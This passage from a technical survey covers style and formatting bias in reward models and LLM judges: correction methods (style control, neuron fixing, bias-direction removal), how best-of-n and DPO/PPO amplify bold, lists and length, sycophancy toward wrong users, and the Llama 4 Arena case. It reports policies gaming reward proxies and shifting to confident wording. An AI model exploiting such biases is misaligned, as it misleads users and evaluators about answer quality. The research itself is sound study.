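$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\sigma\Big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\sum_k\gamma_k z_k\Big),\qquad z_k=\text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A}-f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A}+f_{k,B}}\right).$$

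Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two language models, $f_{k,A}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in model A's answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the effect of that feature on votes. The leaderboard ranks the models by $\beta$, without the style terms. Dividing by the sum makes the differences relative, so 40 tokens against 20 counts as a much bigger difference than 520 against 500.

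| Covariates in the fit | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and Markdown | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Markdown only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If a normalised unit is one standard deviation, an answer one unit longer wins 56% of votes between equally strong models, while an answer with one more unit of lists wins only 51%. The coefficients for Markdown are much larger when the fit leaves out length, so correcting for formatting alone would also partly correct for length. When the fit includes all four covariates, GPT-4o mini falls from sixth place to eleventh and Claude 3 Opus rises from sixteenth to tenth.

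This fit estimates a separate strength for each language model, so a strong model that writes long answers doesn't automatically make length look valuable. The regression on reward scores doesn't make this adjustment. But the fit is still observational. LMSYS gives the example of a step-by-step explanation, which can make an answer both longer and better. The fit would then attribute some of the improvement in substance to length.

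Arena, as the site is now called, still uses covariates in this way. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment to the list of features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site added two more covariates in May 2026, after it began to count votes from comparisons that start in the middle of a conversation. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a model has when the earlier turns were written by a model from the same developer.

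Style effects may not carry over from one task to another. In August 2025, Arena made the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit the default for its search leaderboard because response style affected votes there differently than in ordinary chat.

### Fixing individual neurons

Both of the regressions above work on the output of a judgement that has already been made. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, instead change the reward model's internal activity while it reads a response. Their method, CIRM, covers five features:

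- the number of characters
- the number of paragraph breaks
- the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt
- the number of exclamation marks
- the number of double asterisks, which mark bold text

CIRM first runs 500 RewardBench examples through the reward model and records the activation of every neuron after the last token. For each feature, it selects the neurons whose activations have the most positive and most negative rank correlations with that feature. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM sets these neurons to their median activations from the 500 examples.

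Shinoda and colleagues describe this in terms of causal mediation. A response affects the score directly and also through the selected neurons, whose activations are $m(y)$. The ordinary margin is the total effect (TE) of both routes. CIRM estimates the controlled direct effect (CDE), which is the margin when the neurons have the same fixed values $m^*$ for both responses:

$$\text{TE}=r\big(y_1,m(y_1)\big)-r\big(y_2,m(y_2)\big),\qquad \text{CDE}=r(y_1,m^*)-r(y_2,m^*).$$

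In one example, one answer correctly explains why leaves change colour in autumn. The other is longer and has bold text, but attributes the change to an invented "autumn hormone". FsfairX scored the false answer −3.031 and the correct one −3.047. With the selected neurons fixed, the false answer scored −3.125 and the correct one scored higher, at −3.063.

The controlled direct effect is free of style only if all of style's influence passes through the selected neurons, and it preserves the judgement of substance only if those neurons carry no other information. Selecting neurons by correlation guarantees neither condition. For example, a neuron that responds to how complete an answer is would also correlate with length, and holding it constant would remove useful information.

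CIRM changes few neurons. Shinoda and colleagues tried 100 combinations of how many neurons to fix for each feature. They settled on 21,500 neurons (1.7%) in GRM, a reward model based on Gemma 2 2B, and fixed 1,900 (0.085%) in FsfairX. The neurons most correlated with the five features were mostly in the early layers, which suggests that the networks detect these features before doing most of their processing of meaning. Overlap with the prompt was an exception in FsfairX, perhaps because its training data included summaries, which repeat words from the prompt.

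### Over-correction on RM-Bench

Shinoda and colleagues used RM-Bench to compare CIRM with the length penalty and the regression. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The correct response is more elaborate than the incorrect one on Easy and less elaborate on Hard, and the two have the same style on Normal.

| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average | Easy minus Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
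| **GRM** | | | | | |
| None | 86.7 | 71.5 | 45.7 | 68.0 | 41.0 |
| Length penalty | 84.0 | 71.6 | 51.3 | 68.9 | 32.8 |
| Regression | 69.5 | 70.2 | 67.0 | 68.9 | 2.6 |
| CIRM | 86.2 | 71.9 | 47.6 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| **FsfairX** | | | | | |
| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 | 38.6 |
| Length penalty | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 | 22.8 |
| Regression | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 | −20.4 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 | 39.9 |

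The regression over-corrected FsfairX. Its accuracy rose by 30 points on Hard and fell by 29 on Easy, so it now tends to score the plainer response higher. The average stayed at 71.3% and so doesn't show this reversal.

If the margins follow a bell curve and style adds a fixed bonus to the more elaborate response, the Easy and Hard scores imply a bonus of about 0.60 standard deviations before the correction and −0.30 after it. By this rough calculation, the regression subtracted about one and a half times as much as it should have. This may be because it pools responses to different prompts, which can make a difference between types of prompt look like an effect of length.

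The same method worked well for GRM. Shinoda and colleagues count the drop in the Easy score as damage, but much of the original score came from style favouring the correct response. A reward model that ignored style would score about the same in all three columns, and the corrected GRM nearly does.

CIRM didn't over-correct, mainly because it corrected very little. On RM-Bench, the gap between Easy and Hard shrank by 2.4 points for GRM and grew slightly for FsfairX. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that the method fixed too few neurons in FsfairX. Most of the style bias evidently passes through neurons that CIRM doesn't edit. However, policies trained on CIRM's labels had higher length-adjusted win rates, so the edits may help in some way that RM-Bench doesn't measure.

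A developer choosing a correction by its RewardBench score would have picked the regression, even though it reversed the bias on RM-Bench. The regression raised FsfairX's accuracy on RewardBench from 86.7% to 90.1%, the largest gain of the three methods. Accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.0% where the chosen response was shorter and fell only from 95.1% to 93.5% where it was longer. RewardBench is even less useful for testing corrections for bold text. On pairs where the rejected response had more bold text, every accuracy in the paper is either 66.67% or 100%, so there were probably only about three such pairs.

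The same penalty can also be too weak for some responses and too strong for others. On RM-Bench, GRM still favoured elaborate responses after the length penalty. But when Shinoda and colleagues used GRM to pick the best and worst of five sampled responses, the penalty turned a slight preference for longer responses into a strong preference for shorter ones. The best response was longer than the worst in 54.9% of pairs without the penalty and 25.7% with it.

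*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains why a correction can look complete when the developer tests it. Many corrections amount to subtracting $g\,\phi(y)$ from the reward, where $\phi$ is the unwanted feature and $g$ is its regression coefficient on a fixed set of responses. After the subtraction, the coefficient is exactly zero on those responses but can be nonzero on others.

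Suppose a reward model adds one point per 1,000 characters up to 2,000 characters and nothing beyond that. A developer who fits the correction on responses in this range will subtract one point per 1,000 characters. If the policy later writes answers of 3,000 and 4,000 characters, the correction will subtract one more point from the longer answer, even though the reward model gave both the same bonus for length.

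Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can show whether a policy optimised with the corrected reward will improve, get worse or exploit another shortcut, even if the true quality of every response is known. None of the 30 published works on reducing bias that they surveyed reported enough evidence to determine which would happen. They recommend testing a correction with at least two policies, using best-of-n selection or training, and measuring several features of the resulting responses.

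### Removing a bias direction

Fein and colleagues, who tested reward models with lengthened mathematics solutions, also used those solutions to correct the models. Their method looks for a direction in the network's internal representation instead of individual neurons. Let $h$ be the vector of features that the reward head receives at the end of a response. They average $h$ over the long correct solutions and over the short correct ones, and take the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as the bias direction $p$. The correction removes the part of $h$ that lies along $p$:

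$$p=\frac{\bar h_{\text{long}}-\bar h_{\text{short}}}{\lVert\bar h_{\text{long}}-\bar h_{\text{short}}\rVert},\qquad h'=h-\alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p.$$

If the reward head is linear, with weights $w$, the new score is

$$r'=r-\alpha\,(w\cdot p)(p\cdot h).$$

At $\alpha=1$, the long and short solutions used to find the direction get the same average score. Both sets answer the same questions correctly, so differences in correctness can't distort the estimate as they can in a regression. However, the lengthened solutions are single rewrites, and any other change the rewriter made consistently also becomes part of the direction.

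The method can correct a bias either towards or against long answers. On RewardBench 2, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the older DeBERTa model, which favours long answers. Skywork-V2 on Llama 3.1 had penalised the lengthened solutions, so a length penalty would have made its problem worse. With this method, its correlation rose slightly, from 0.27 to 0.31.

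Fein and colleagues used the same procedure on hedged answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. Removing the direction for hedging reduced this loss. After the removal, the models preferred direct answers on questions where they ranked the answers correctly, and hedged answers where they ranked them incorrectly. Removal also reduced a preference for answers in certain positions in a list of options, but in only three of the five models.

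The strength $\alpha$ matters because removing too much of the direction destroys useful information about confidence along with the bias. In another test, the researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to each answer and checked whether the reward models preferred high confidence when they had picked the right answer. For Skywork-V2 on Qwen 3 8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at $\alpha=1$, then fell to 0.01 at $\alpha=1.5$. For the Llama version, it was 0.35 both before the correction and at $\alpha=0.5$, but only 0.13 at $\alpha=1$.

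General accuracy fell only slightly. The five models' average on RewardBench 2 dropped from 70.1% to 69.3% when the researchers removed the length direction, and was also 69.3% when they removed the directions for length, position and hedging together. Their formal test only ruled out a loss of five points or more, about the spread among the five best models on the leaderboard.

They also compared their method with Huang and colleagues' regression in best-of-64 selection, where the reward model chooses among answers to the same prompt. On AlpacaEval prompts, removing a length direction reduced the average absolute correlation between length and score within each prompt from 0.10 to 0.04 and improved the length-adjusted win rate for four of the five reward models. The regression did worse on both measures, probably because it removes the correlation across all prompts together. *ODIN*'s quality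 head has the same weakness. On school mathematics, removing the direction raised the accuracy of the selected answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Fein and colleagues call biases that respond to this treatment low-complexity, and include length, hedging and position among them. They class agreement with the user and sensitivity to the style of particular language models as high-complexity. When a user suggested a wrong answer to a question that the reward model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. Removing a direction for agreement couldn't reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing some other loss.

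They did not test bold or lists. Bold seems well suited to linear removal, since a program can produce pairs that differ only in bold. Lists may be harder, because their effect on Skywork-V2-8B's scores depended on the kind of prompt. Removing a single direction could remove a reasonable preference for lists in instructions along with an unwanted one elsewhere.

### Prompt-template bias

Preference pairs may contain no information about whether a format suits the prompt. Suppose every request for an academic paper comes with two papers, and every request for a short brief comes with two briefs. Both responses in a pair then have the same format, so a reward model could add any bonus for the paper format without changing the difference between their scores. The bonus matters when a policy answers a request for a brief with a paper. Wang, Shi and colleagues call this prompt-template bias in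 *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In one of their examples, the prompt asked for an advertising phrase about healthy eating, and an ordinary reward model scored a technology article on the theme higher (−3.01) than an actual advertisement (−3.15).

Their method, Prompt Bias Calibration, adds a second output to the reward model at the last token of the prompt. This output, $C$, learns to predict the average score of the responses to that prompt through an extra term in the training loss:

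$$\eta\Big[\big(r(x,y^+)-C\big)^2+\big(r(x,y^-)-C\big)^2\Big].$$

The developer then subtracts $C$ from the scores during PPO.

Despite its name, this method acts mainly during training. The network computes $C$ before it processes the response, so subtracting $C$ lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt by the same amount and can't change their order. It also doesn't change which policy is optimal under PPO's objective because, as Lamparth and colleagues note, a shift that depends only on the prompt doesn't affect this optimum. Yet the new reward model scored the advertisement above the article, at −4.19 against −5.76. The extra loss term, or chance differences between training runs, must have caused the change.

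It isn't obvious why the extra term would help. If $C$ equals the average of the two scores, the term reduces to $\eta/2$ times the squared margin, so it discourages large margins and isn't directly related to format. In practice a linear output can't predict every average exactly, so the term also pushes the averages for different prompts somewhat closer together. Wang and colleagues did find that the differences in average score between formats shrank.

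Used on its own, the method reduced the accuracy of reward models based on Llama 2 7B from 89.7% to 74.0% on RewardBench's Chat category, and from 41.9% to 34.4% on Chat Hard. A version that also corrects for length scored 88.2% on Chat and 45.4% on Chat Hard at the main settings. These reward models were weak, with only about 30% accuracy on Safety, so the effect on current ones may differ. RRM's mixed pairs address the missing information more directly, because the losing response was written for another prompt and often has a different format.

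## What happens when a policy is trained against the reward

If a reward model gives a small bonus for bold text, the harm is limited while the model only ranks pairs of existing responses. Once a developer uses its scores to select a policy's responses or to train the policy, the bonus applies on every prompt, so the share of responses with bold text can grow far more than the size of the bonus suggests.

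### Why a small bonus grows

Suppose the quality of a policy's responses is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 30% of the responses contain bold text, regardless of quality. The reward model measures quality perfectly but adds 0.1 for bold. In best-of-n selection, a bold response with a quality of 0.93 scores 1.03 and beats a plain one with a quality of 0.97.

Any bold response with a quality above 0.9 beats every plain response. These make up 3% of what the policy writes, so the chance that *n* samples contain none of them is $0.97^n$. When there are none, the winner has bold about 30% of the time, as before. The share of winners with bold is therefore about

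$$1-0.7\times0.97^n,$$

which is 38% for 4 samples, 57% for 16 and 90% for 64. The winner is never more than 0.1 worse than the best response available, so a test of quality would hardly detect the change.

This growth depends on quality having a ceiling. With many samples, several candidates come close to the ceiling and differ by less than the bonus, so the bonus for bold determines which one scores highest. If quality had no ceiling and followed an exponential distribution with the same standard deviation, the average gap between the top two would not shrink as *n* grew, and the share with bold would never pass 38%. Real policies probably fall in between. There are only so many ways to improve a short explanation of boiling water, but the policy can add bold to any version of it.

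Training has a similar effect. The policy that maximises the PPO objective, which is the reward minus a KL penalty with price $\beta$, is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If bold is unrelated to quality, a reward bonus of $b$ for bold multiplies the odds of bold by $e^{b/\beta}$. With $b=0.1$ and $\beta=0.05$, the odds rise by a factor of 7.4, and the share of responses with bold goes from 30% to 76%. With $\beta=0.02$, the share reaches 98%.

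Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general version for any feature. Let $p$ be the share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt that have the feature. Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over those responses, $m_0$ the average over the others, and $Z$ the average over all of them. Training changes the share by

$$\frac{p(1-p)(m_1-m_0)}{Z}.$$

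The factor $p(1-p)$ is close to zero if the policy almost never uses the feature, so the share can't grow much at first. The exponential gives great weight to the highest scores, so a few extremely high-scoring responses with lists can make lists more common even if responses with lists score lower on average.

The formula does not depend on why responses with the feature score higher. If a policy's better answers also tend to have lists, lists will become more common even when they have no effect on the reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) gives an example with a policy whose responses were better when they contained the keyword "AI". Three reward models designed to be robust, InfoRM, WARM and RRM, gave these responses higher average scores, so best-of-n selection still amplified the keyword. Quality was only part of the reason, because all three also favoured responses with the keyword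 when the content was similar, WARM in 96.8% of pairs.

### Bold and lists after selection and training

Zhang and colleagues first used the reward models they had biased towards bold, lists or both for best-of-*n* selection with Llama-3-8B-it. With the reward model biased towards both, the share of responses with bold rose from 42.8% to 51.9% as *n* grew, and the share with lists rose from 57.1% to 64.4%.

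They then trained the same policy with offline DPO. The policy wrote five responses to each of 59,000 prompts, and each reward model labelled the best and worst of the five. All four trained policies used more bold and lists than the original. One of the four reward models was trained on the filtered data without any injected pairs and had been neutral on lists in the removal test. Its policy still used more lists, possibly because lists are correlated with better answers.

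To compare offline and online training, Zhang and colleagues switched to a version of Llama 3 that rarely used bold. Both kinds of DPO used the same 60,000 prompts and the reward model biased towards both patterns. Offline DPO used all the prompts at once, with responses from the starting policy. Iterative DPO used them in three rounds of 20,000, with new responses from the current policy each round. The table also includes two policies that other developers trained from the same starting point, using reward models without the injected bias. The figures are percentages.

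| Policy | Responses with bold | Responses with lists | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted wins | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.4 | 27.0 | 10.2 | 76.9 | 30.0 | 63.4 |
| Offline DPO | 4.2 | 44.8 | 21.4 | 79.4 | 31.4 | 63.4 |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 80.5 | 30.7 | 62.8 |
| PPO | 22.7 | 46.9 | 28.8 | 73.6 | 30.6 | 64.0 |
| **Other developers' policies** | | | | | | |
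| RLHFlow, iterative DPO | 41.5 | 48.7 | 31.3 | 82.1 | 30.9 | 64.0 |
| OpenRLHF, PPO | 7.9 | 57.4 | 33.4 | 74.1 | 30.6 | 67.7 |

The odds that a response used bold rose about 12-fold with offline DPO and about 100-fold with iterative DPO. The share of responses with lists was only two percentage points higher with PPO than with offline DPO, which could easily be chance, so the evidence that online methods amplify formatting more is stronger for bold than for lists. RLHFlow's policy used bold even more often, so a policy can also learn to use bold frequently from an ordinary reward model.

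Online methods can reinforce a formatting bias more because they train on new responses from the updated policy. Offline DPO can reward bold only where the starting policy used it. That policy used bold in 0.37% of responses, so if these were evenly distributed, only about 2% of prompts would have bold in any of their five responses. The first round of iterative DPO produced about the same bias as offline DPO with a third as many pairs, so new responses evidently mattered more than extra pairs from the old policy. If the policy then used bold in 4.2% of responses, about 19% of prompts in the next round would have a response with bold, and the reward model could favour it in ten times as many comparisons.

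A weaker KL constraint may explain some of the difference. Zhang and colleagues replaced the reference model after each round, so the KL penalty no longer held the policy close to its starting point. In the idealised formula, three such rounds would multiply the odds of bold by $e^{3b/\beta}$ instead of $e^{b/\beta}$. Their PPO runs also began with a KL coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for DPO. Comparing policies that have diverged equally from the starting policy would show how much of the effect comes from online sampling itself.

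The same kind of amplification has affected wording in a deployed model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces ChatGPT's growing use of creature metaphors to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward favoured outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins over other outputs for the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, the habit also grew by nearly the same proportion in responses without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then found many such outputs in a later model's fine-tuning data. Training on such data can reinforce a habit even after the original reward is gone.

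### Whether robust reward models train better policies

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to score paraphrases consistently and compared it with an ordinary one. Each reward model selected the best of 64 responses from the same policy. In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the selected responses. Llama-3-70B judged the results and preferred those from the consistent reward model in up to 59% of cases.

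Because judges often favour longer responses, Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on pairs whose lengths differed by at most three tokens. The consistent reward model won 58% of these pairs for best-of-64 on RewardBench prompts, 57% on UltraFeedback prompts, and 52% after fine-tuning. Each figure comes from only 100 to 250 pairs, so 52% is indistinguishable from a tie and the other two are weak evidence of a gain.

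To test CIRM, which fixes the activations of neurons associated with style, Shinoda and colleagues used reward models to label training pairs for DPO. The labels covered five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. The next table shows the resulting policies' win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in per cent, both length-adjusted (LC) and ordinary, and their MT-Bench scores out of ten. The reward model INF-ORM has 70 billion parameters, and GRM has 2 billion.

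| Reward model | Llama-3-8B: LC wins | Wins | MT-Bench | Gemma-2-9B: LC wins | Wins | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 26.1 | 32.1 | 7.34 | 48.4 | 40.2 | 7.83 |
| GRM | 37.5 | 47.5 | 7.45 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 8.01 |
| GRM with length penalty | 44.5 | 40.2 | 7.29 | 61.5 | 50.0 | 7.84 |
| GRM with CIRM | 41.9 | 50.1 | 7.53 | 59.2 | 56.6 | 7.89 |
| FsfairX | 37.8 | 49.7 | 7.64 | 55.3 | 58.6 | 8.07 |
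| FsfairX with CIRM | 39.5 | 51.2 | 7.62 | 57.8 | 60.5 | 8.15 |
| INF-ORM | 40.6 | 49.6 | 7.42 | 59.0 | 61.5 | 8.11 |

For Llama-3-8B, GRM with CIRM scored slightly higher than INF-ORM on all three measures. The differences on AlpacaEval are 1.3 and 0.5 points over 805 prompts, so it is safer to say the small reward model matched the large one. For Gemma-2-9B, the two were level on length-adjusted wins, but INF-ORM was clearly ahead on ordinary wins, and adding CIRM slightly lowered GRM's ordinary win rate and MT-Bench score.

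INF-ORM was the most accurate of the three reward models, scoring 96.6% on RewardBench and 75.0% on RM-Bench, compared with 89.1% and 68.6% for GRM with CIRM. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that higher accuracy on these benchmarks didn't correspond to better policies. One possible reason is that INF-ORM depends on style as much as the smaller models do. It scored 92.8% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons and 52.4% on Hard, a gap about as large as GRM's. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest PPO policy.

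Correcting one bias can also make a policy worse in another respect. Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from Skywork-V2-8B, using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm related to PPO. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the score for every 100 tokens and ran each setting with four random seeds. The table compares the runs with no penalty to those with the 8-point penalty.

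| Measure | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged, so the penalty caused the damage. The penalty didn't change accuracy on multiple-choice questions, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have called the correction a success. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the result to optimisation pressure moving from length to confident wording. Shorter answers may also have lowered accuracy directly by leaving less room for reasoning. In a milder example from Shinoda and colleagues, the length penalty on GRM made Gemma's answers shorter but increased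 their average number of exclamation marks from 0.50 to 0.66.

### Judges that favour formatting

The win rates in these experiments come from language models, which may favour formatting themselves. In Zhang and colleagues' removal test, GPT-4 Turbo, the judge on AlpacaEval 2, preferred the bold version in 80% of pairs and the plain version in 1%, with ties in the rest. In one of their examples, two answers correctly calculated the length of a building's shadow, and GPT-4 preferred the more rigorous one until the researchers put parts of the other in bold, after which it preferred the other.

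The rise in win rates after training is hard to interpret. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, iterative DPO tripled the length-adjusted win rate, while scores in mathematics and code changed by less than four points. The policy may have become more helpful in ways that those tests don't measure, but it also used bold about 70 times as often, which the length adjustment doesn't correct for.

Bold is a less likely explanation for CIRM's gains over the uncorrected reward models, because CIRM hardly changed the amount of it. Before DPO, Gemma's answers to MT-Bench questions contained an average of 14.8 pairs of asterisks. Training with GRM's labels raised this to 21.2, and adding CIRM lowered it only to 20.1. But a judge biased towards formatting and length could make more effective corrections look worse. With FsfairX, regression on length reduced the average from 18.6 pairs to 14.2 and also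 shortened the answers. The ordinary win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 58.6% to 51.3%. The answers may have lost useful content, or the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, may have scored them lower because they were shorter and had less formatting.

In Wu and colleagues' experiment, matching the responses for length still leaves differences in formatting. The consistency penalty may have strengthened the reward model's preference for formatting, and a judge with the same preference would count that as an improvement. The judge, Llama-3-70B, also wrote the paraphrases used in training, so it isn't fully independent.

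A judge's preference for Markdown would be less of a problem if readers shared it. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested whether they do with 30 pairs of responses, one in Markdown and one in prose. Two people preferred the Markdown version in 57% of their 60 verdicts. Four of the five language-model judges chose it between 17 and 40 percentage points more often than the people did. With so few verdicts, the human rate could plausibly be from about 45% to 70%, but some of the judges were well above that range.

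GPT-4o was the exception, with a rate close to the human one. Shinoda and colleagues used it as the judge for MT-Bench, so those scores may be less distorted than the ones from AlpacaEval. CIRM changed the MT-Bench scores by +0.08, −0.02, −0.12 and +0.08, an average of almost zero. TruthfulQA doesn't need a judge because it measures the probabilities that a policy assigns to true and false answers. CIRM raised the TruthfulQA score in three of four cases, but never by more than one point. The evidence that CIRM improves policies is therefore much weaker without GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts.

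*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that five language-model judges from 2026 all still had a bias related to verbosity, although the best-known bias of earlier judges, a preference for answers in a particular position, had almost disappeared.

Neither Wu and colleagues nor Shinoda and colleagues had people compare the policies' responses, and both acknowledge that their automatic judges are a limitation. Human evaluation would be a better test, especially if raters checked facts as well as giving an overall preference. It would be easier to remove the Markdown from both policies' responses before running the automatic judge. If a policy's advantage then disappeared, it probably came from formatting.

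### Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena

Human voters can reward style too. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in Chatbot Arena, where it ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Users noticed that the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in Arena, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena, which ran the site, released more than 2,000 of the comparisons for public review and changed its leaderboard policies. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), it criticised Meta for not making clear that the entry was a custom model optimised for human preference.

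The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reports that the entry fell from second to fifth place with style control, which adjusts for length and Markdown. This suggests that style won it some of its votes. The drop may understate the effect, because the original form of style control doesn't adjust for emojis or a cheerful tone. The entry still ranked fifth after the adjustment, but, as *What Wins a Vote?* points out, arena rankings measure which answers people prefer and don't directly measure whether the facts are right.
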